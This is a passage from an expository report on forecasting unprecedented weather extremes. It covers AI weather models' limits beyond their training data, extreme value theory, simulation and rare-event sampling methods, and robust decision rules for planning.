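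It would be going too far to say that FourCastNet had learned the physics of cyclones. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a cyclone roughly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure and r is the distance from the centre. The right side gives the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, where V is the wind speed and f depends on latitude. The cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this balance. FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms. The full version could therefore forecast the strongest cyclones fairly well without reproducing one of their basic physical relations. Sun and colleagues conclude that the other version failed mainly because it lacked examples of strong storms.

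The experiment covers one model and one kind of event. It also left a gap between training and test, with no storms between Category 2 and Category 5, so it provides little evidence about storms slightly stronger than any in the training data. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but did not retrain any of them.

### Dubai's rainfall of April 2024

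On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai, and the event as a whole caused about $3 billion in insured losses and five reported deaths. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how three AI models forecast the storm. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. In the ERA5 reanalysis, 12-hour rainfall averaged 60 mm across a 100 km by 100 km square around the city. The highest value for that square in the training data was 33 mm.

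GraphCast (from Google DeepMind) and AIFS (from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ECMWF) both forecast peaks above 50 mm five days ahead, and underestimated the three-day total by only about 10% and 15%, respectively. GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead, and AIFS had comparable skill at seven to eight days. FuXi, a Chinese model, got the timing and location right but forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately, so this success was not unique to the AI models.

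These figures are averages over a large area, and some places received much more rain. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports 144 mm at Dubai Airport and a 24-hour total of 259.5 mm at the wettest station. Someone deciding whether to close an underpass would need to convert the area average into a local amount.

The storm resembled the wind and humidity example above. The amount of moisture carried north was unprecedented for Dubai, although neither the northward wind nor the low-level humidity was unprecedented on its own. Sun and colleagues consider two ways a model could have forecast the storm. It could use extrapolation, learning from weaker storms near Dubai to predict a stronger one, or translocation, learning from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong and worked in the same way.

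Their first evidence for translocation is that the training data contained such storms. They tracked mid-latitude cyclones between 20°N and 50°N from November to April, excluded rain from tropical cyclones, and found many storms with more than 60 mm in 12 hours, the wettest with 126 mm. The moisture transport was not unusual among these storms either.

They also measured how much a six-hour rainfall forecast for Dubai depends on the weather elsewhere. GraphCast's forecast drew on most of the globe, and AIFS's on a wide band of latitudes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that the models learned from distant storms. Such learning may not require a forecast to depend on distant weather, because GraphCast uses the same parameters in many places. Training on storms in Florida could therefore affect its forecasts for Dubai even if each forecast used only local weather.

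Sun and colleagues could not afford the most direct test, which would be to retrain GraphCast without the similar storms. They instead continued its training on data from 2008 to 2017, after capping the rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai region at 15 mm per six hours. This substantially changed how much heavy rain GraphCast forecast across the northern mid-latitudes, but had little effect in the tropics, where other processes produce the heaviest rain. Sun and colleagues take the test as further support for translocation. But capping rainfall trains the model on false examples, which the cyclone experiment avoided by only withholding real ones. The test can show that storms elsewhere influence GraphCast's forecasts, but not how well it would have forecast Dubai's storm without ever training on similar ones.

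Five other storms each brought about 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, which is within the worldwide range of the training data, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. If it underestimates storms within that range, it is unlikely to have forecast Dubai's by extrapolating from weaker ones. Its success in Dubai also looks less remarkable, because 60 mm was about the most it forecast for any of the five.

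These low forecasts may be due more to smoothing than to the rarity of the events. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, so their forecasts flatten sharp peaks, especially at longer lead times. FuXi's rainfall forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, although the storm was equally rare in its training data both times. Sun and colleagues therefore attribute much of FuXi's error to smoothing, and say it could have hidden some ability to extrapolate in the other models.

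### Finding an analogue before the event

The number of analogues for Dubai's storm depends on the area searched. Faranda, Pons and colleagues (2024), in *2024/04/16 Dubai Floods*, compared it with earlier depressions over the region and called it a "largely unique" event. Sun and colleagues looked for storms of its type across a whole band of the northern hemisphere and found many. Both descriptions can be correct, but the second is more relevant to a model trained on the whole globe.

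A wide search can also turn up false analogues. Someone checking FourCastNet's reduced training data for low pressure would have found thousands of examples in the mid-latitudes and might have concluded that the model could forecast a Category 5 cyclone. To reject those examples, they would have needed to know that mid-latitude storms and tropical cyclones work differently. Choosing analogues therefore requires understanding the process, as choosing a curve did in the crop example.

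Planners could search for analogues once a forecast shows a storm approaching, which would help if the forecast were roughly right. But the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones forecast Category 5 storms as moderate ones, so a planner using it would have looked for precedents for a moderate storm and found many. Searching before there is a forecast avoids this problem, but only for kinds of events that someone has thought of.

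Forecasts do seem to be worse for events with few analogues. Messori and colleagues describe a version of FuXi, built for longer-range forecasts, that was skilful three to four weeks ahead for cold spells in Eurasia, but less skilful for a cold spell that had an unusual circulation and few precedents in the training data.

Transferring knowledge between places is probably harder in farming than in weather forecasting. The same physical laws govern the air everywhere, but farms differ in their soils, crop varieties and methods, and records often omit these differences. That may be one reason the models that predicted yields in unfamiliar African countries did so badly on Rwanda. The effect of a hot season on yields in one country is a good guide to its effect in another only if the crops respond similarly.

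An analogue such as a storm in Florida can help a model forecast what will follow from the present weather over Arabia. But insurers and drainage engineers need to know how often such weather will reach Dubai, which the analogue does not show. In the cyclone study, Sun and colleagues warn that AI models used to simulate long spans of climate may give unreliable return periods for events stronger than those in their training data.

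### When the whole world leaves its past range

Translocation works only if a similar event has happened somewhere, and no hotter place exists to supply training data for the hottest places. A temperature in the training data can also occur alongside conditions it has not been recorded with, such as Spanish heat during Scotland's longer summer days.

*Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) simulated the February 2017 storm that damaged the spillways of California's Oroville Dam as if it had occurred in a warmer future climate and in a cooler past one. It compared the resulting changes in AI models' forecasts with those in a physics-based model's. In the warmer case, two versions of FourCastNet lost almost all of the difference between the future and present storms within 24 hours. The AI models also showed weaker changes than the physics-based model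 in the milder, cooler case, especially over land. The comparison uses the physics-based model as the truth, so it measures agreement with that model and not with a real warmer storm.

Rackow and others reached a more favourable result in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024), which, according to Sun and colleagues, showed that AI models keep fairly robust short-term skill under climate change. This may be compatible with the cyclone experiment, in which a model did well on ordinary weather but failed on the strongest storms. A short forecast also starts from the current state of the atmosphere, which already includes the extra warmth.

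Some learned models may be able to produce events more extreme than any in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents StormGen, which generates sequences of rainfall. Its developers set a boundary to separate the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity from the rest, then removed all 96 storm windows beyond it from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey. They generated 32 versions of each removed storm from its initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. Many of these versions were beyond the boundary, and some approached the longest and most intense of the removed storms.

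StormGen is a counterexample to the idea that learned models can never produce events outside the range of their data, but its task was easier than FourCastNet's. Users prompted it to produce an extreme storm, while a weather forecaster has to predict whether one is coming. Generating storms outside that range also does not establish how often they should occur.

Forecasts of record-breaking weather can't settle the matter on their own. Messori and colleagues find that physics-based models still do better on records, while *Beyond the record* (2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) report better results for AI models that give probabilities. But a local record may be well within the worldwide range, so a good forecast of one could come from translocation, where the model uses what it learned from other places.

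Predicting the climate decades ahead is even harder, because no observed starting state includes the future warming. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from forecasting rare weather, since a model must respond correctly to influences on the climate that nobody has observed. It adds that today's AI weather models depend on physics-based models for their training data and usually for their starting conditions. Developers could also train AI models on physics-based simulations of warmer climates, but Messori and colleagues describe this approach as largely untested for forecasts beyond the historical range.

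## The view that unseen extremes can be bounded by statistics and simulation

A drainage engineer can't estimate how often heavy rain will fall in Dubai from similar storms elsewhere. Statisticians estimate such frequencies from the highest values in the local record, using a theory of how those values behave. Climate modellers simulate far more years of weather than anyone has observed and look for extremes among them.

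### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory uses only the extremes in a record, because ordinary days dominate a curve fitted to every day of the year and make it unreliable for estimating the hottest day in a century. In the block-maxima method, an analyst divides the record into blocks, usually years, and keeps the highest value from each, so 40 years of daily temperatures yield 40 values.

The method relies on a theorem that resembles the central limit theorem for averages. If the highest of a very large number of independent values settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to a single family, whatever the distribution of the individual values. The family is the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, in which the chance that a year's maximum stays below x is

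exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ sets roughly where a typical annual maximum lies, and the scale σ sets how much the maxima vary from year to year. The shape ξ controls the tail. If ξ is positive, very high values become rarer only slowly, and there is no upper limit. If ξ is zero, they become rarer exponentially, again without a limit. If ξ is negative, values above μ − σ/ξ have zero probability. To allow for climate change, analysts can let μ rise with global temperature, which raises any upper limit by the same amount.

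The T-year return level is the value that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T. Setting the formula above equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives

μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1]

Suppose the temperature on a town's hottest day of the year has a distribution with location 35 °C, scale 2 °C and shape −0.2. For the 100-year level, −ln(0.99) is 0.01005, and raising that to the power 0.2 gives 0.3985. The level is therefore 35 − 10 × (0.3985 − 1), or about 41.0 °C. The upper bound is 35 + 2/0.2, or 45 °C. The table shows the effect of changing only the shape.

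| Shape | 100-year level | Upper bound | Return period of 45 °C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 41.0 °C | 45 °C | Never exceeded |
| −0.1 | 42.4 °C | 55 °C | About 1,000 years |
| 0 | 44.2 °C | None | About 150 years |
| 0.1 | 46.7 °C | None | About 60 years |

Changing the shape parameter from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the 100-year level by 1.4 °C but raises the bound by 10 °C. The shape is also the hardest of the three parameters to estimate. With 40 annual maxima, its standard error is around 0.1, so an estimate of −0.2 is quite compatible with a true value of −0.1 and just about compatible with 0. A planner can therefore put some trust in the 100-year level but hardly any in the bound.

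The threshold method uses more of the data. An analyst keeps every value above a high threshold, say 33 °C, so a summer with three separate hot spells contributes three values instead of one. The analyst then fits the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those values exceed the threshold. Its shape parameter has the same meaning as the GEV's. Lowering the threshold adds data but includes ordinary days, to which the theory doesn't apply.

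Both methods assume that future extremes will arise in the same way as recorded ones. Southeast Texas gets heavy rain from both thunderstorms and tropical cyclones, so a record containing mostly thunderstorms could give a precise but badly wrong figure for the worst cyclone. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* reports that when NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, updated its Texas estimates in 2018 to include Hurricane Harvey, its estimate of the 100-year rainfall over 24 hours around Houston rose by more than 3 inches (76 mm).

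### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In late June 2021 the temperature in Portland, Oregon, reached 46.7 °C, 5 °C above the city's previous record. According to Berkeley Lab's *Leveraging extremal dependence to better characterize the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave*, temperatures across much of the region exceeded the upper bounds estimated from individual stations' records, even when the estimates accounted for climate change. Those bounds had implied the heatwave was impossible, although weather services forecast it several days ahead. *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (2024) reports that heatwaves in Russia and France also exceeded bounds estimated beforehand.

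These cases make bounds seem to fail more often than they do, because people mostly check them after an extreme heatwave. But with thousands of weather stations and such uncertain shape estimates, some fitted bounds are sure to be too low. An alternative is to use physical limits on temperature from atmospheric theory. *Data-driven upper bounds* points out that these limits generally correspond to idealised conditions that may rarely occur, so they could be far above anything a town will experience.

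Attribution studies estimate how much climate change altered an event's probability. The 2021 heatwave exceeded the upper bound of the fits to earlier years, so those fits gave it a probability of zero. To get a nonzero probability, an analyst has to include the 2021 temperature in the fit, add data from other stations, or change the method. Including the 2021 temperature is reasonable because the event did happen, but the estimate of the heatwave's rarity then depends partly on the heatwave itself.

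World Weather Attribution, an international group that publishes rapid studies of extreme weather, concluded that the Pacific Northwest heatwave was rare or extremely rare in today's climate and virtually impossible without human-caused warming. The group estimated that such a heatwave occurs about once in 1,000 years, according to Climate.gov's *Preliminary analysis concludes Pacific Northwest heat wave was a 1,000-year event…hopefully*. That estimate assumes that the usual statistical rules still hold. The article adds that if warming has set off an unknown process that amplifies heat, such an event might come once in 50 years.

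Other researchers used different statistical methods. Berkeley Lab's researchers fitted a spatial model to all the stations in the region together, allowing for the tendency of many stations to have extreme heat at the same time. Many apparently impossible temperatures fall within the fitted bounds when analysts pool stations, because the pooled data give a more precise estimate of the tail than one station can. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* applied the threshold method to Portland and found a heavy tail, with a return period of 300 to 1,000 years. It links the tail to the city's maritime climate, which skews summer temperatures towards occasional very hot days. Sea air usually keeps Portland cool, and temperatures can rise a long way when that cooling fails.

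In a large set of simulations with the climate model CESM2, temperatures as far above normal as those of 2021 occur about once in 100,000 years. The estimates therefore range from once in 300 years to once in 100,000 years, though they concern slightly different quantities. That range is very wide for an event that people had already measured, and a planner working before 2021 would have known even less.

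### Longer records

One remedy is to extend the record with earlier events, such as the 1821 hurricane at the Battery. Old harvest diaries, ships' logs and flood marks on buildings can add centuries of rough evidence about the worst years. Even an undated mark helps a little, since a single flood line near the top of a 300-year-old wall limits how often the river can have risen that high.

Natural proxies go back further. Trees grow narrower rings in dry years, and large floods leave layers of sediment. Tree rings have shown that the 1922 agreement dividing the Colorado River among American states relied on flow measurements from an unusually wet period. Tree rings are better for studying long droughts than short extremes, because a ring reflects a whole growing season and can't show that one afternoon reached 46 °C. The older evidence also needs adjusting for today's warmer climate.

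### Pooling simulated seasons

Weather services have already simulated thousands of seasons that never happened, because they test seasonal forecasting systems by rerunning them for past years. They simulate each season many times, starting from slightly different versions of the conditions at the time. The atmosphere is chaotic, so after a few weeks the runs have little in common and each amounts to a separate version of that season.

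After record rain flooded the Thames valley in the winter of 2013–14, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, pooled simulations of this kind to look for plausible events missing from the record. Researchers call the method UNSEEN, for "unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles". The study found that planners could have anticipated rain as heavy as that winter's. In any given winter, southeast England had a 7% chance of at least one month wetter than the record for that month. With several other regions of England and Wales included, the chance that at least one region would break a monthly record was 34%.

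Pooling simulations lets analysts count extremes instead of extending a fitted curve. For example, forty runs for each of 35 winters would provide 1,400 simulated winters, about 14 of which should exceed the 100-year level. That count would still vary by about a quarter through chance, and a 10,000-year event would probably not appear.

Analysts also must check that the simulated winters resemble real ones. They draw many samples from the simulations, each as long as the observed record, and see whether the observed average, spread and skewness fall within the range of values across those samples. A model that fails this test needs correcting or replacing. Passing is weaker evidence that the model is right about the 1-in-1,000 winter, because 35 observed winters provide very little information about events that rare.

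### Making a simulated extreme worse

Ensemble boosting starts from the extremes that a simulation has already produced. A modeller picks the worst heatwaves in a long climate simulation, goes back to a point days or weeks before each one, and reruns the model many times with tiny changes to the atmosphere. Most reruns give a similar or milder heatwave, but a few give a hotter one. In *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting*, Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues (2023) used this method to simulate a Pacific Northwest heatwave hotter than the one in 2021. They also found that heatwaves much hotter than any observed were possible around Chicago and Paris.

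So a climate model could have shown in advance that the heatwave was possible, even though the station-by-station fits ruled it out. But the basic method does not give a probability, because the modeller starts every rerun from conditions chosen for being dangerous.

*Gray Swan Factory* (2026) uses gradient descent, rather than random changes, to adjust the starting state towards a chosen outcome, with a penalty for moving too far from the observed state. Starting from Hurricane Fiona, which hit Canada in 2022, the search found a nearby state that led to a storm like Hurricane Sandy. The paper also reports results for four other recent storms. An emergency planner in New York could use such a storm to test an evacuation plan, but the search does not estimate how likely the storm is.

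### Rare-event sampling

Rare-event sampling produces extremes and keeps track of their probability. Suppose one simulated summer in ten develops a strong ridge of high pressure, and one ridge in a hundred ends in record heat. The record heat then has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so 400 ordinary runs would probably miss it, but they would contain about 40 ridges. A modeller could stop the other runs and make ten slightly different copies of each ridge, each with a tenth of the original weight. About four of the 400 copies should end in record heat. Their combined weight is 0.4, and dividing by the original 400 runs gives the correct probability of 1 in 1,000.

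Choosing which runs to copy is difficult. The traditional method copies the runs that are already hot, which works for season-long averages. It works badly for a week of heat caused by a high-pressure system that forms quickly, because today's temperature is a poor predictor of the temperature several weeks later.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used an AI weather model to choose which climate simulations to continue. They trained it on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, and ran 400 PlaSim simulations from 2 July towards a target date of 1 August. At regular intervals, the AI model forecast how each run would develop, and the algorithm copied the runs heading for extreme heat and stopped less promising ones. PlaSim still computed all the weather in the final runs, so errors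 in the AI forecasts made the search less efficient without changing the physics.

PlaSim needs so little computing power that Lancelin and colleagues could run it 50,000 times without any selection, which gave them an answer close to the true one. They compared week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest.

| Method | Result for return periods |
| --- | --- |
| 400 runs with AI-guided selection | Accurate up to 50,000 years |
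| 400 runs without selection | Accurate up to about 50 years |
| 400 runs, selecting those already hot | Levelled off beyond about 100 years |
| 50,000 runs of the AI model alone | Wrong even at around 10 years |
| Threshold fit to 400 runs | True value within the error range, but the range was up to four times as wide |

The third method produced a false upper limit on heatwaves, much as the station fits did in the Pacific Northwest. The threshold fits varied so much with the years sampled that Lancelin and colleagues considered them unreliable. For events with a 10,000-year return period, the AI-guided method was usually more than 100 times as efficient as unselected runs. The exception was the precision of the French estimates, where the gain peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

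The comparison used a constant climate, and Lancelin and colleagues say it does not address how well PlaSim's rare events match real ones. A planner who wants the chance of a real heatwave in France would have to repeat the exercise with a better climate model. The planner would not have 50,000 runs to check the answer against, because a detailed model takes too much computing power to run that many times.

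### Using AI models as the simulator

AI models take so little computing power to run that some researchers would skip the physics-based model and generate the extremes directly with AI. The AI-only runs failed in Lancelin and colleagues' comparison, which is a reason for caution, but later results from the same research groups are more encouraging. In *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather*, Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues (2026) trained two AI models on 100 years of PlaSim data and compared them with a further 92,000 years from PlaSim.

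Both models produced events well beyond the range of their training data, but their estimates of return periods were often wrong. According to the slides, this was partly because of smoothing and partly because the models did not include soil moisture, which affects how hot the land gets. Correcting just the models' mean and standard deviation made their estimates more accurate than those from extreme value theory.

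This seems to conflict with the cyclone experiment, in which FourCastNet could not forecast storms stronger than those it had trained on. One possible explanation is that the heatwave models trained on data from the whole globe, so heat new to France may have had precedents elsewhere. Another is that a record heatwave may be a stronger version of an ordinary one, whereas a Category 5 cyclone depends on feedbacks that are barely present in weak storms. Neither study tested these explanations.

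Huge sets of AI simulations can also make extreme value fits more precise. The standard error of the shape parameter shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so 4,000 simulated summers would reduce it from about 0.1 to 0.01. In the earlier example, changing the shape parameter from −0.20 to −0.19 moves the bound by only half a degree. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) finds that combining these simulations with extreme value fits can reliably estimate very extreme rain and heat in the United States, provided that the AI model imitates real weather well. The paper calls this a critical assumption and recommends more research on whether such models are fit for the purpose.

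Some AI models produce weather directly from random noise, and users can steer them towards a kind of event. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) steered one towards tropical cyclones and calculated how many times more likely the steering had made each sample. Dividing by that ratio recovers the original probability. The calculation worked only with weak steering, because strong steering made the ratios vary so much that a few samples dominated the estimate.

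### Generated storm catalogues

Flood engineers often need descriptions of whole storms more than a single rainfall total, because the same amount of rain can cause very different floods. *Generated storm lifecycles* scaled historical rainfall patterns to 429 mm in 24 hours and ran each through a model of two Houston watersheds, Greens Bayou and Halls Bayou. The middle 80% of the peak flows ranged from 4,090 to 10,135 cubic metres per second. A standard design storm with the same total spread evenly over the area produced a peak of 4,642, near the bottom of that range.

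Stochastic storm transposition, the traditional way to get more storms, moves observed storms from the surrounding region over the site of interest. The paper's StormGen model instead generates new storms, after training on 268 rainfall events from a single decade. Of the most severe 2% of storms in a reference set, 45% had close counterparts in StormGen's catalogue, compared with 33% in an equally large catalogue of observed storms and 3% in the transposed catalogue. The first two figures are within each other's error ranges, so StormGen did about as well as real data, and it did far better than transposition.

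StormGen's hardest test was Hurricane Harvey, which the developers had left out of the training data. They gave it one hour of rainfall from near the time of landfall and generated 64 continuations. These lasted between 32 and 96 hours and, like Harvey, brought repeated bursts of rain. Over the next 24 hours, the median continuation dropped 268 mm on the two watersheds, compared with 168 mm in the reference data, and one in ten dropped more than about 460 mm.

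StormGen therefore overshot the rainfall by 60% in the typical case. The paper acknowledges that its storms tend to be too long and too wet. It recommends using them to test flood defences, but says their frequency and size need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return levels. The 6,000 generated storms all derive from ten years of weather, so they are not equivalent to 6,000 observed storms.

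There is little evidence that generated storms would improve flood planning. The paper reports that a larger catalogue matched more of the flood responses set aside for testing, raising coverage from 60% to 76% in one place and from 72.4% to 96.6% in another. The experiment behind the second pair of figures used slightly altered historical storms in place of StormGen's output, so it supports having more varied storms but does not test StormGen.

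### Training forecasters on simulated extremes

Simulated extremes could also supply the strong storms that the historical record lacks when AI weather models are trained. A press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026) claims that as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve an AI model's ability to predict gray swans.

The release describes no experiment and gives no accuracy figures. It publicises an article in *SIAM News*, a mathematics society's newspaper. In the article, Sun and colleagues say that adding to the training data helps with extrapolation, but they do not mention five cases. The closest support is *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, the abstract of a talk by Pedram Hassanzadeh. He worked on both the cyclone study and the AI-guided sampling. The abstract reports that "just a few samples" from a physics-based model can be enough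 to retrain an AI model to forecast gray swans accurately, but it gives no numbers either.

It is plausible that five violent cyclones are enough, because a model that already forecasts ordinary weather well might need only a small adjustment. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong Atlantic storms could still forecast them after training on strong storms elsewhere. But training on five violent cyclones could also make a model forecast them too often. A convincing test would measure false alarms as well as hits and use storms unlike the five in training. Until such results appear, planners have no good reason to assume that five is enough.

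Hassanzadeh's abstract also proposes a cycle in which AI-guided sampling generates new extremes, the AI model trains on them, and the improved model guides the next round of sampling. This could fill gaps efficiently, but it would also pass any error in the physics-based model's extremes on to the AI forecaster.

### Errors that more simulation can't remove

The main objection to all these methods is that errors in the simulator carry over into the extremes it produces. Suppose the town in the earlier example has a true location of 35 °C and scale of 2, but the simulator's values are 34 °C and 1.8. With enough runs, the simulator will give a very precise estimate of the 100-year level, 39.4 °C, but more runs will not correct the error in it. The town will actually exceed that temperature about once every 19 years.

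AI models can pick up such errors from their training data. *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (2026) estimates how often cyclones form, using a model trained on ERA5 data with a one-degree grid (roughly 100 km). That grid blurs the small, intense core of a hurricane, so the data contain too few storms of Category 3 and above. The study therefore counted storms whose pressure fell to 975 hPa instead of the lower pressures typical of major hurricanes.

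Finer grids reduce the blurring. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) presents an AI version of X-SHiELD, a global physics-based model with a 3 km grid. The AI version uses less than one three-hundredth of the computation. Its developers took particular care to match X-SHiELD's most extreme values. A close match lets researchers study those extremes with much less computation, but the AI version will also repeat any errors X-SHiELD makes about the strongest storms.

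Planners can correct errors in the average and the spread, because a few decades of observations are enough to measure both. In the town's case, this would fix the whole problem. An error in the shape of the tail is much harder to find. Lancelin, Bouchet and colleagues (2026), in *Solving the lack of data issue for machine learning*, say that nobody can directly validate AI estimates of events with return periods longer than the historical record. They instead treat one simulator as the truth and test another method against it, which shows whether the method works in the simulated world.

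Learned climate models can be partly checked against observations from outside their training period. *Deep Learning Atmospheric Models Reliably Simulate Out-of-Sample Land Heat and Cold Wave* (2025) ran two such models using observed sea temperatures from 1900 to 2020 and focused on the years before 1960, which were not in their training data. Both models broadly reproduced how often heatwaves and cold waves occurred. This is good evidence that they can handle a different climate, but the early twentieth century was cooler than today, so it is weaker evidence about heat beyond the modern range.

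Modellers can also examine whether an extreme develops realistically. In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) had an AI model generate 1,000 66-hour histories that all ended in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. The region actually warmed rapidly over those days, but every generated history began warmer than the real one, by up to 5.8 °C, and stayed warm. A health service that rehearsed its response with these histories would be preparing for heat that was already present, rather than for the rapid warming that was the actual problem.

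## The view that plans should be chosen to withstand a range of outcomes

Estimates of how often a heatwave like the Pacific Northwest's would occur ranged from once in 300 years to once in 100,000. Advocates of robust planning think that a planner can often choose sensibly without settling which estimate is right. The planner specifies an uncertainty set, the outcomes or probability distributions that a plan must withstand, and looks for a plan that does tolerably well across the whole set. The choice of plan depends heavily on what counts as "tolerably well" and on what the set contains.

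### Maize or sorghum

A grower has to divide some land between maize and sorghum before knowing whether the season will bring a drought. Per hectare, maize earns 1,000 in a normal year and loses 600 in a drought. Sorghum earns 500 in a normal year and 200 in a drought. Drought has occurred in 5% of the years on record. If maize takes up a share m of the land and sorghum the rest, the average hectare earns

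500 + 500m in a normal year, and

200 − 800m in a drought.

A grower who maximises expected value weights these results by their historical frequencies. Planting only maize averages 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 600 = 920, planting only sorghum averages 485, and every mix falls in between, so the grower plants only maize. This makes sense for someone who can absorb the losses in bad years. But the chance of at least one drought in 20 years is 64%, and a single loss of 600 per hectare might put a small farm out of business.

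Under the worst-case rule, the grower chooses the plan whose worst year is least bad. A drought year is the worst year for every mix, and planting more maize always makes it worse, so the grower plants only sorghum. The choice is the same whether droughts come every other year or once in a thousand years, because the rule doesn't take frequency into account.

Minimax regret is a compromise in which the grower chooses the mix whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a plan earns and what the best plan for that year's weather would have earned. All maize is best in a normal year, so a mix with maize share m has a regret of 500(1 − m). All sorghum is best in a drought, so the regret is then 800m. The largest regret is smallest where the two are equal, at m = 5/13, or about 38% maize. With that mix, the grower misses out on about 308 per hectare in either kind of year.

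Oddly, though, adding a crop that the grower never plants can change the mix of crops chosen under the regret rule. Suppose the grower could also plant a fodder crop that earns nothing in a normal year but 600 in a drought, when fodder is scarce. The best possible result in a drought rises from 200 to 600, so every mix of maize and sorghum has 400 more regret in a drought. Maize's share of the land then falls from 38% to about 8%, even though none of the land goes to the fodder crop.

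Finally, a lender might insist that the farm never lose more than 300 per hectare in a season. That requires 200 − 800m to be at least −300, so maize can cover at most 62.5% of the land. A grower who wants the highest average within this limit plants that much.

| Rule | Share of maize | Normal year | Recorded drought | Long-run average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | 100% | 1,000 | −600 | 920 |
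| Loss limit of 300 | 62.5% | 813 | −300 | 757 |
| Minimax regret | 38% | 692 | −108 | 652 |
| Worst case | 0% | 500 | 200 | 485 |

### Allowing for a wrong probability

Expected value treats the historical probability of 5% as correct, and the other rules don't use it to set their limits. Distributionally robust optimisation allows for the historical probability being somewhat wrong. It considers every probability within a stated distance of the historical one and picks the plan whose worst average result across them is best.

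Suppose the 5% comes from two droughts in 40 years. If the true yearly chance were 15%, a record with two droughts or fewer would turn up about one time in twenty, so the grower might allow for any chance up to 15%. At 15%, all maize averages 760 and all sorghum 455, and the grower still plants only maize. In fact all maize remains the best plan until the drought probability may exceed 5/13, or about 38%. Past that point the grower switches to all sorghum in one jump, because average income changes in a straight line with the share of maize and the best plan is always at one end of the line. (The fraction 5/13 turns up again because the break-even probability q solves 500(1 − q) = 800q, the same equation as for minimax regret.)

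Allowing for a wrong probability has much in common with disliking risk. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a theorem that links the two. It shows that a planner who uses any of a broad class of risk measures judges plans as if by their worst average result over some set of probability distributions. For example, a grower might judge each plan by its average result in the worst tenth of years. Half of those years are droughts and half are normal, so planting all maize averages 200 and planting all sorghum averages 350. A risk-neutral grower would calculate the same averages after raising the drought probability to 50%. It is therefore hard to tell from a robust plan whether the planner distrusted the data or disliked risk.

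### A drought outside the set

In a drought worse than any on record, maize might lose 2,000 per hectare and sorghum 400. A mix would then earn −400 − 1,600m, so even planting only sorghum would exceed the loss limit of 300. The plan with 62.5% maize, which lost exactly 300 in the recorded drought, would lose 1,400.

No mix of the two crops solves this problem, but the grower could plant only sorghum and hold a cash reserve of 100 per hectare, or buy insurance that pays that much. Keeping 62.5% maize would require a reserve of 1,100. The grower could also leave a quarter of the land unplanted and put sorghum on the rest, which limits the loss to 300 but lowers the average in the recorded climate from 485 to about 364.

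Under the worst-case rule, the grower would not farm at all, because empty land earns nothing and every planting plan could lose money. Planting only maize still has the higher expected value until the yearly chance of extreme drought reaches about 21%, on top of the 5% chance of ordinary drought.

The loss limit failed because the grower had checked it only against the recorded drought. The arithmetic was correct, but it could not have shown that a worse drought was possible. A robust plan is guaranteed to work only for the outcomes in its uncertainty set, and planners have to identify those outcomes by other means, such as extreme value fits or simulations.

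### The general forms

The same choices arise in problems with thousands of decisions. Let x be the plan, z the uncertain outcome and ℓ(x, z) the loss from plan x when z happens. Stochastic programming, the traditional approach, assumes a known distribution P and minimises the expected loss:

min over x of E_P[ℓ(x, z)]

Robust optimisation, which Kuhn and colleagues trace to a 1973 paper by Soyster, replaces the distribution with a set U of possible outcomes:

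min over x of { max over z in U of ℓ(x, z) }

Distributionally robust optimisation uses a set D of possible distributions, often known as an ambiguity set:

min over x of { max over Q in D of E_Q[ℓ(x, z)] }

The first two forms are special cases of the third. If D holds a single distribution, the problem is ordinary stochastic programming. If D holds every distribution over the outcomes in U, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes robust optimisation.

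Most recent work centres D on the historical record and includes every distribution within a chosen distance of it. The choice of distance decides whether unseen events can enter at all. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for separate outcomes is

KL(Q, P) = Σ q ln(q/p)

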